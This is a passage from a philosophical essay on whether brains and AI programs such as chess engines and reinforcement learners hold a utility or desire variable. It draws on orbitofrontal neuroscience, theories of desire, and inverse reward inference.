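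An actor-critic program still needs a numerical reward to calculate its errors. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards on a common scale in this sense, but point out that these rewards need not obey the rules economists set for utility, such as transitivity. Their alternative therefore does not use a value to make choices, but it still uses a number during learning. Similarly, AlphaZero's scores for finished games shaped its network during training but had little direct effect on most moves.

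Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, builds a defence on this distinction. Sripada separates a currency for deciding from one for learning, and a currency for comparing options from one at a "meta-level". Both distinctions help with Hayden and Niv's examples. The actor-critic program could have a common currency for learning even though it chooses without one. The person looking for an apartment might count wins because scoring every apartment isn't worth the effort, which would be a value judgement about how to choose.

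This defence makes the common-currency view compatible with more of the evidence but harder to test, since a failure to find values at the moment of choice no longer counts against it. Other researchers still think the brain represents values during the choice itself. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* models a circuit with offer value, chosen value and choice neurons. It treats menu invariance and the stimulation experiments as support, but leaves open how the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas divide the work.

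### Making a food unwanted

Outcome devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on what an outcome is worth now. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it an injection that makes it ill after eating. The rat then returns to the lever, but no food comes out. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be using its knowledge of what the lever produces and how good that food is now, because it never pressed the lever and got the unwanted food. If it keeps pressing, psychologists call the behaviour a habit.

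Three versions of the two-room program would respond differently if the payment at A's exit fell to 0:

| What the program stores | Next move |
|---|---|
| The payments and the map | Right, since Q(Left) is now 0 |
| Only the figures 9 and 8.5 | Left |
| Only its two instructions | Left |

The test separates the first program from the other two, but it doesn't separate a program with outdated values from one with no values. So a rat's habit could come from a stored estimate of how good pressing is, or from a policy that involves no such estimate.

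Hayden and Niv's alternative has trouble explaining cases where an animal does stop at once. An actor that has learned only "press the lever" would not change when the food makes the animal ill somewhere else. It could have learned a separate policy for when the animal is full, if the animal had been full during training, but not for an illness the animal had never had. Still, the result doesn't require a common scale, since a rule such as "don't work for food that made you ill" would also produce it.

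Devaluation has also changed how some researchers see the orbitofrontal cortex. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of the juice experiment in which rats choose between kinds of food pellet by touching a screen. Inactivating the outer part of the area had no effect on the choices of well-trained rats. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) got the same result for the inner part in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. The same inactivation did disrupt the rats in a different task, so the method was working.

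Other experiments had conflicting results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that inactivation made the relative values of juices change erratically and made choices more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both an orbitofrontal area and a connected region deeper in the brain. Training may explain part of the conflict, since Zhou and colleagues note that some of the contrary results come from animals with less experience of the task. After enough practice, a rat might choose between familiar pellets without working out their values again.

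The researchers then gave well-trained rats one kind of pellet to eat before the test. Normal rats went on to choose that pellet less often if it was the less preferred one but more often if it was their favourite, so eating beforehand did not simply make a food less attractive. When the orbitofrontal cortex was inactive, the earlier meal no longer affected the rats' choices, but their established preferences stayed the same. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai similarly report that damage to this area in animals greatly weakened the effect of fullness on choices, although basic food preferences survived and the animals could still get full.

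The results make more sense if the orbitofrontal cortex helps to work out what an option is worth when something has changed than if it stores the utility. If it stored the utility, removing it should remove the preferences. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that its main role is to represent the structure of a task, from which the brain can predict value among other things. In one of their experiments, rats smelled sequences of odours that predicted whether a response would earn a reward. One combination of the cells' signals tracked the current value, and the others tracked which of 24 positions in the task the rat had reached. Value and position could be separated mathematically, even though the same cells carried both. But the researchers found the value signal by specifying in advance which positions had a reward.

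### Is the changed value a utility?

The orbitofrontal signals change with an animal's needs. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys choose between pairs of rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, some lost more appeal than others, and the cells' responses fell accordingly. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, responses to an odour associated with a juice also weaken after an animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

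This is good evidence that the signals are related to how much the animal wants something, not only to what it is. But it also suggests the signals are derived, because the brain recalculates them when the animal's condition changes. Under the test that looks for numbers the program doesn't calculate from anything else, the utility would have to come earlier in the calculation, perhaps in a fixed rule that takes thirst as an input, like the one for water in the two-room building. The experiments haven't found such a rule or shown that the brain stores it in one place.

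Devaluation by illness also leaves open why the rat stops pressing the lever. The rat may now expect the food to make it sick, in which case its belief about the food has changed and its dislike of sickness is the same as before. Or the taste itself may have become disgusting, which is more naturally a change in what the rat likes.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argued in 2013 that the search for "true" utility in the brain is futile. Economists already have decision utility, which summarizes choices, and psychologists have experienced utility, which is how good or bad something feels. Glimcher had proposed a third quantity that the brain literally computes. As Petracca reports the argument, this neural utility gives researchers one more quantity to choose between and doesn't settle what the other two are. For example, someone might regularly pick crisps over fruit, enjoy the fruit more,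 and have value cells that fire most for chocolate. An economist would give the crisps the highest utility, and a psychologist would give it to the fruit. Neural utility would be highest for chocolate, but the recordings would give no reason to favor that measure over the other two.

Sripada offers the most promising reply, by distinguishing the mechanistic models of cognitive science from axiomatic ones. A mechanistic model describes what produces a choice, so it can be right or wrong whatever economists mean by utility. If changing the cells' activity changes what the person picks, in the direction and by the amount the model predicts, the model explains something that a summary of past choices could not. In the example, researchers following this approach would ask why the cells that fire most for chocolate don't make the person pick it. The researchers might be missing a later step, or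 they might have been wrong to call these value cells. But even a complete answer would explain only how the person comes to pick the crisps, and the person might still be better off eating the fruit.

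## Whether choosing the criterion is a value judgement

Suppose a programmer copies Shannon's evaluation function but types 30 for the value of a knight instead of 3. The program now gives up its queen, worth 9, whenever doing so wins a knight. It may want knights, or it may want to win and overrate them, or the 30 may just be a fault. Everyone can see the number and how the program uses it, so choosing between these descriptions depends on what would make such a number a desire. Philosophers have proposed several answers for people and animals, which lead to conflicting conclusions about the 30.

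### What makes a state a desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. The belief condition excludes mere tics, since a woman who tends to stutter does not therefore desire to stutter. If the results of a search count as beliefs, the program desires knights, because it plays whatever moves its search shows will win one.

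Functionalist theories require more. A desire has to play enough of the roles we associate with desires, such as combining with beliefs to produce action, causing pleasure and drawing attention. Philosophers sometimes picture this role as a "desire box" in the mind, next to a "belief box". In Shannon's program the lists of legal moves would go in the belief box and the evaluation function f in the desire box, because minimax uses the lists to find positions and f to rank them. But the program feels no pleasure, so whether f counts as a desire depends on how much of the role is enough. According to the encyclopedia, theories of this kind often leave that vague.

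*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses an objection to defining desire by action alone. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say he wants the radios on. The program with the typing error resembles him because it pursues knights and nothing else in it explains why.

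Another approach starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's comparison of a shopping list and an inventory, which *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells. The two can contain the same words. If the shopping bag doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the bag, but if it doesn't match the inventory, the mistake is in the inventory. Beliefs are like inventories and desires are like shopping lists, and philosophers call this difference "direction of fit".

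When Black captures White's queen, f falls by 9, as a record of the pieces on the board should. The weight of 9 stays the same and still steers the program towards positions where it has a queen. So the total looks like a belief about the board, and the weight looks like a desire. However, the weight may change between games. If a programmer adjusts the weights to fit the results after every hundred games, the weight of 30 soon drops back towards 3, as an overestimate would. Without such adjustments, it stays at 30 however many games the program loses.

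Philosophers disagree about what direction of fit is. In Michael Smith's dispositional account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire persists and disposes the person to change things. The encyclopedia also describes a version in which beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. A reader of the code can check whether the 30 changes when knights turn out to be weak, but nothing in the program specifies whether it ought to.

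Millikan bases a standard of this kind on history. In her theory, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why things of that type still exist. A state is directive, like a shopping list, if its proper function is to guide the mechanisms that use it into producing what it represents. A state is descriptive if it has to be true for the mechanisms that use it to perform their own functions in the normal way. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. For example, the eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping objects out of the eye, although most blinks don't keep anything out.

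If programmers have copied Shannon's formula from engine to engine because it wins games, then the 30 is a defect in a device for winning. But if a toy company kept selling the faulty version because children enjoy watching it chase knights, the 30 in the toy would be serving its purpose. The two programs could be identical in every line, so if Millikan is right, knowing a program completely does not always include knowing what its parts are for.

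Millikan also argues that some states describe and direct at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "here's food" and "come here and eat". The chicks probably respond directly, without inferring what to do from a belief about the food and a desire to eat. Millikan thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useless to an animal until it can combine them.

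The transformer that learned chess from Stockfish's ratings is a close parallel to the hen's call. Its win percentage for a move describes how good the move is and also gets the program to play it, because the program plays the move with the highest percentage. Asking whether the percentage is a belief or a desire may be like asking whether the hen is announcing food or inviting the chicks to eat. Shannon's f is less like the hen's call, because it rates positions several moves ahead and the program has to combine it with the lists of legal moves before it can act. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if theories like Millikan's treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, they have to treat all representations that way. In that case the label would apply to f but wouldn't distinguish it from anything else in the program.

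Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state that shapes behaviour represents something only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, but a brain state that makes a monkey grasp an object, using whichever fingers suit it, represents grasping. Small changes to the state should also make small changes to the outcome. The instruction "Left" in the shortest two-room program is a trigger. The 30 passes both tests, because it can lead to the capture of a knight by a pawn, by a bishop or after a long manoeuvre, and if we lower it to 8, the program stops giving up queens for knights but still gives up rooks. The score for a win also passes both tests, so they don't tell us which of the two numbers is the program's basic goal.

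Timothy Schroeder, later working with Nomy Arpaly, proposed that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it drives a certain kind of learning. Shannon's program never learns, so by this theory it desires nothing. AlphaZero would have desires while it was training and would lose them when its programmers removed the training code, even though its next move would be the same. According to the encyclopedia, critics find it hard to accept that a creature could want sunny days but have no tendency to seek or enjoy them. A chess engine that has stopped learning is the opposite case, because by this theory it has no desires, but it does everything a player who wanted to win would do.

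Philosophers also dispute which part of the reward system contains the desires. Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder agree that the brain constantly calculates how much reward it is receiving and how much it expects next, and that it learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that registers received reward, while Pober identifies them with the part that predicts reward. In AlphaZero's training, received reward corresponds to the final score and expected reward to the network's estimate v.

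Pober's example is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he hadn't really wanted a Milky Way, only perhaps a taste that he falsely believed it would have. Pober thinks he did want the Milky Way. AlphaZero resembles Homer when it heads for a position with v = 0.8 and the game ends in a draw.

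Pober's main argument is that a desire has to cause the action that gets the desired thing, and received reward comes too late to do that. Arpaly and Schroeder object that an expected reward is a prediction, which can be true or false, while a desire can't be either. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and that they differ in what a person should do if it is overcast. A person with the belief should revise it, while a person with the desire should make it sunny if they have a machine that controls the weather. This reply depends on the same "should" that a reader can't find in the code.

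For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, searching for the right variable may be a mistake. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains his comparison of several ways to predict what a system will do. One can use the laws of physics, knowledge of the system's design, or the "intentional stance", which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. People take the intentional stance when they play against a chess computer and expect it to notice a threat and defend. They don't need to know which variable, if any, holds the goal.

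In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. He doesn't conclude that every interpretation is equally good. A passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, a page on Lancaster University's website, describes patterns in human affairs that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor". Someone who assumes that the faulty program wants to win and judges well will mispredict it whenever it can trade its queen for a knight. Assuming that it wants knights gives better predictions, but so does assuming that it wants to win and overrates knights, at least in ordinary positions. An interpreter could choose between these two by picking the one that makes the program more rational, as Ku's charity condition does, and would then say that the program wants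 knights.

| Theory | What decides the matter | The knight's weight of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the program is disposed to bring about | A desire for knights |
| Direction of fit | Whether the number gives way to evidence | A desire during play, more like a belief if somebody keeps adjusting it |
| Selected function | What earlier copies did that got them copied | A defect in the engine, but working as it should in the toy |
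| Reward learning | What drives learning | No desire, since the program doesn't learn |
| Intentional stance | Which interpretation predicts best | A desire or a misjudgement, if both predict equally well |

Some of these disagreements are less serious than they look. One person can call the 30 a desire and another can call it a defect without contradiction, if the first is talking about what the program does now and the second about where it came from. But someone who has to decide what to do for the program still needs to know which of these facts matters.

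### Two meanings of "normative"

In Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, the choice of a criterion is normative if no observation of the agent can settle it. In another sense, a claim is normative if it is about what ought to happen or whose wishes somebody ought to serve. A choice could be normative in the first sense without being a value judgement of this second kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann put the missing assumption into a formula for how probable a policy π is if the agent has the reward function R:

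P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The formula sums over all possible planners p, so using it requires P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. In the earlier chess example, an engine might take the free knight and let Black escape with perpetual check. A piece collector would certainly do this, but an engine that wants to win would do it only if its search was too shallow to see the draw. If half of all engines that want to win search too shallowly, the move is twice as probable for a collector as for an engine that wants to win, and if only one in a hundred does, the move is a hundred times as probable.

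We can't get that figure by watching the engine's moves. We might survey other engines, but we would first have to know which of them have winning as their goal. So the figure is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Yet it is only an estimate of how common shallow searches are, and two people could disagree about it while agreeing completely about how to treat the engine.

Science depends on many assumptions that the evidence doesn't prove. For example, past observations don't logically imply that the laws of nature will be the same tomorrow, but people who assume they will be aren't making a value judgement. An assumption can therefore go beyond the evidence without being a claim about what ought to be served.

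Armstrong and Mindermann compare inferring a human's reward function from behaviour to Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The comparison holds in that both inferences need an extra premise. But a burglar's desire for somebody's television is a fact about the burglar, not an "ought". Even if we knew exactly what the burglar wanted and had nothing left to infer, we would still have to decide whether to help.

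Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The second part comes closer to a value judgement, because calling a choice a mistake means applying a standard to it. A reader who calls the two-room program short-sighted, rather than just impatient, for discounting at 0.7 is saying that it should have given later points more weight. The program has no standard of its own for how to weigh the future, so the reader has to supply one.

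The disagreements about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann cite are, on their own, only weak evidence that values are involved, because people also disagree about matters of fact, such as distances and ages.

The purpose of inferring a reward function matters more. Armstrong and Mindermann want an AI system to act on people's behalf, so their reward function has to both explain what people do and set the system's goal. Choosing a reward function is a value judgement by definition if the term means whatever a helper should pursue. If it means whatever best explains behaviour, the choice may still go beyond the evidence, but more as the choice of a scientific theory does.

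### Choosing a model for a purpose

On a rival view, whether to call a variable the utility depends on one's purpose, much as a traveller's choice between a metro map and a street map depends on the journey. The maps leave out different things, and either can be wrong about the city, but choosing one doesn't require a judgement about which journeys people ought to make.

Different people would need different maps of the faulty chess program. An opponent who wants to predict its next move can treat f as its goal, since the program picks moves by f. A programmer looking for the error has to treat winning as the goal, because otherwise the 30 would not be an error. Someone who wants to know how the program would play if stalemate counted as a win needs to keep the final score separate from f. For a similar reason, Ward's theory of representation is that we should say a state represents an outcome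 when saying so helps explain how the system reaches that outcome in varying conditions.

The purpose can also affect whether a utility function is the right kind of model. *On Goal-Models* suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be. A rocket aimed at a target keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. An architect with a vision of a cathedral may likewise be unable to say how far a rival design falls short, or what chance of getting one design would make up for losing another.

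A commenter on *On Goal-Models* gives an example that adapts easily to chess. Someone trains a network to predict what happens in recorded games, gives it the input that White eventually wins, and plays whatever moves it predicts for White. This program has no reward function or utility function, and it may not even be possible to get a probability of winning from it. Its goal appears only in the input about how the game ends, which looks like a piece of information. The commenter adds that such programs don't reliably pick the action most likely to produce the stated outcome. One could still write down a utility function that roughly fits the program's moves, but it wouldn't describe how the program finds them.

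Rajcic and Søgaard defend a strong version of this view, in which several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They also point out that goals can be more or less detailed. A tennis player might want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within a certain time. Likewise, if an engine has always won by checkmate before move 60, its past games are consistent with the goal of winning, of checkmating or of checkmating early.

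To show that looking inside a network doesn't help identify its goal, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Each task was to sort points from two bell-shaped clouds, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to give reliable results, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can carry out the same task.

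They admit that the failure may come from the kinds of patterns their classifiers tend to learn. This is a serious possibility. A tiny network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b computes 6x whether a and b are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. If only one of the weights is negative, it computes −6x. A classifier that looks at a and b separately and adds up the evidence will find no pattern, although the product of the two weights determines which function the network computes. An easier way to find out what a network has learned is to run it on points from both tasks and see which it sorts correctly.

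That could fail too. If the clouds are centred on −2 and 2 in one task and on −3 and 3 in the other, a network that divides the points at 0 does well at both. Nothing in the finished network would then favour either task, so one would have to ask how it was trained. A chance-level result could come from a poor classifier or from missing information, and only the latter would support Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion. Their experiment also concerns the weights of networks that only sort points, so it doesn't tell us much about probes of a network's activity, such as the one that found Gemma's preference vector.

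Even if a measure of goals only describes how well a model fits a system, that fit is a matter of fact. Someone's purpose determines which predictions to test, but anyone who counts how often "it wants knights" correctly predicts the faulty program's next move will get the same answer.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that people who argue over which number is the goal may be confusing form with meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho take its meaning to be a preference among policies, and they describe reward shaping as a change of form that keeps the meaning. On this account, the two-room program's original and shaped rewards are two ways of writing the same goal, so there would be no reason to ask which is the real one.

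However, getting from form to meaning takes rules for how rewards combine over time and for when the result counts as a preference for one policy over another. The two-room program's rewards, for example, express a preference for Left with the original planner and for Right with the greedy one. Abel and Ho say that people often leave these rules unstated because they are so familiar. Someone reading unlabelled code has to find the rules as well as the rewards, which brings back the problem of the planner.

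Some goals can't be expressed as a simple reward table. For example, the counter might pass through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, with the goal of using the same door both times. Each reward in the table can depend only on the current room and door. Ranking left-left above left-right requires a higher reward for the left door in the second room, but ranking right-right above right-left requires a higher reward for the right door there, so no such table can express the goal. Abel and Ho report a proof that simple rewards can't express some preferences of this kind, and a later result that gives the exact conditions under which they can. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time.

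In these results, such axioms only specify which preferences the notation can express, although people sometimes defend them as standards every rational agent ought to meet. Choosing the notation therefore isn't a value judgement either.

But a preference among policies leaves out some things a helper would need to know. One of the earlier rewritings gave the two-room program 9 points for entering room A and nothing for leaving it, without changing the program's choices. Suppose a helper can put the counter in room A but can't let it use the exit. This help is worth nothing under the original table and 9 points under the rewritten one, so the tables differ as guides to helping the program even though they are equivalent as guides to its choices.

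### A present for a chess engine

Suppose somebody wants to benefit a chess engine that is playing White. White has a king on h1 and a rook on g2, Black has only a king on a8, and it is Black's turn. White can force a win. The benefactor can persuade Black to resign, change the engine's evaluation to 1,000 for every position, or add a white queen on c7, which would end the game in stalemate.

| Present | Material | Evaluation | Result |
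|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | +5 | White can force a win |
| A queen on c7 | +14 | +14 | Draw |
| An evaluation of 1,000 everywhere | +5 | +1,000 | White may fail to win, since all positions look equally good |
| Black's resignation | +5 | +5 | White wins |

If the utility is material, the benefactor should give the queen. If it is the number that the evaluation function produces, the benefactor should change that number. If the utility is the final score, the benefactor should talk to Black. So the choice of label matters to the benefactor in a way that it doesn't to an opponent who only wants to predict the next move.

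Facts about the program count strongly against changing the evaluation. If the engine were offered a choice between leaving its evaluations alone and setting them all to 1,000, it would rate the options equally, because both lead to the same position on the board. Its present evaluation function compares positions and can't compare states of its own memory. The engine uses the number to rank outcomes, so making the number larger doesn't give it a better outcome. This argument might not apply to a creature with feelings. Some philosophers define desire by what a creature would enjoy, and on their view a change that only made the creature seem to have won might have some appeal.

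A similar choice can show whether an engine favours an extra queen or a win. Suppose we offer it either the current position or the same position with a queen added on c7, which is stalemate. A version that scores stalemate as 0 chooses the current position, which it scores as +5. A version that only counts material scores the position with the queen as +14 and chooses that. The two versions have different code, so we can find out which position a given engine would choose.

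Black's resignation is a harder case. The rules of chess treat it as a win, but Shannon's formula covers checkmate and not resignation, and nothing in the program determines whether the two are equally good. A person who wanted to win might be delighted or might feel cheated of the mate. The program has never had to distinguish them, so there may be no fact about which it wants. To be safe, the benefactor could persuade Black to walk into checkmate instead. Checkmate is one way of winning rather than a means to it, so the encyclopedia would call a desire for it a "realizer" desire.

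A benefactor of the engine with the typing error could give it knights, which it will sacrifice almost anything to get, or correct the 30, after which it would win more games and chase fewer knights. Under the action theory, the benefactor should give it knights. Millikan's theory, applied to the engine and not the toy, suggests correcting the 30. The benefactor can predict how the engine will play in either case, so a better prediction wouldn't help them choose.

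Asking how the engine would correct itself doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on the correction procedure. An engine that adjusted its weights to the results of its games would lower the 30, which suggests that winning is the more basic goal, but an engine that adjusted them to the number of knights it captured would not. Nothing in the faulty program determines which procedure to use. We can work out what each would produce, but saying that the benefactor should follow one of them requires a further judgement. If nothing can be good or bad for a chess engine, then none of these presents benefits it, whichever variable explains its moves.

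People do have interests, so the question has practical consequences for them, and Pober discusses one involving addiction. Pober cites evidence that an addict's reward system keeps overestimating how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that the extra motivation this produces isn't part of the addict's intrinsic desire, so the addict deserves less blame. Pober replies that this argument fails if desires belong to the part of the system that predicts reward, though there may be other reasons to blame addicts less.

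Suppose someone's brain expects a reward of 10 from a drug and 6 from a meal, but then receives 4 from the drug and 6 from the meal. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, this person desires the meal more, and on Pober's, the drug. A helper who always gives people what they most want would bring the meal on the first theory and the drug on the second.

Both theories accept all four numbers. Pober chooses the expected rewards because they come before the action and help cause it. That is the right kind of reason for a theory of what moves people, and further brain research could strengthen or weaken it, but it isn't a reason to bring anyone the drug. A helper could fully accept Pober's theory and still bring the meal by giving up the rule that people should get whatever they most want.
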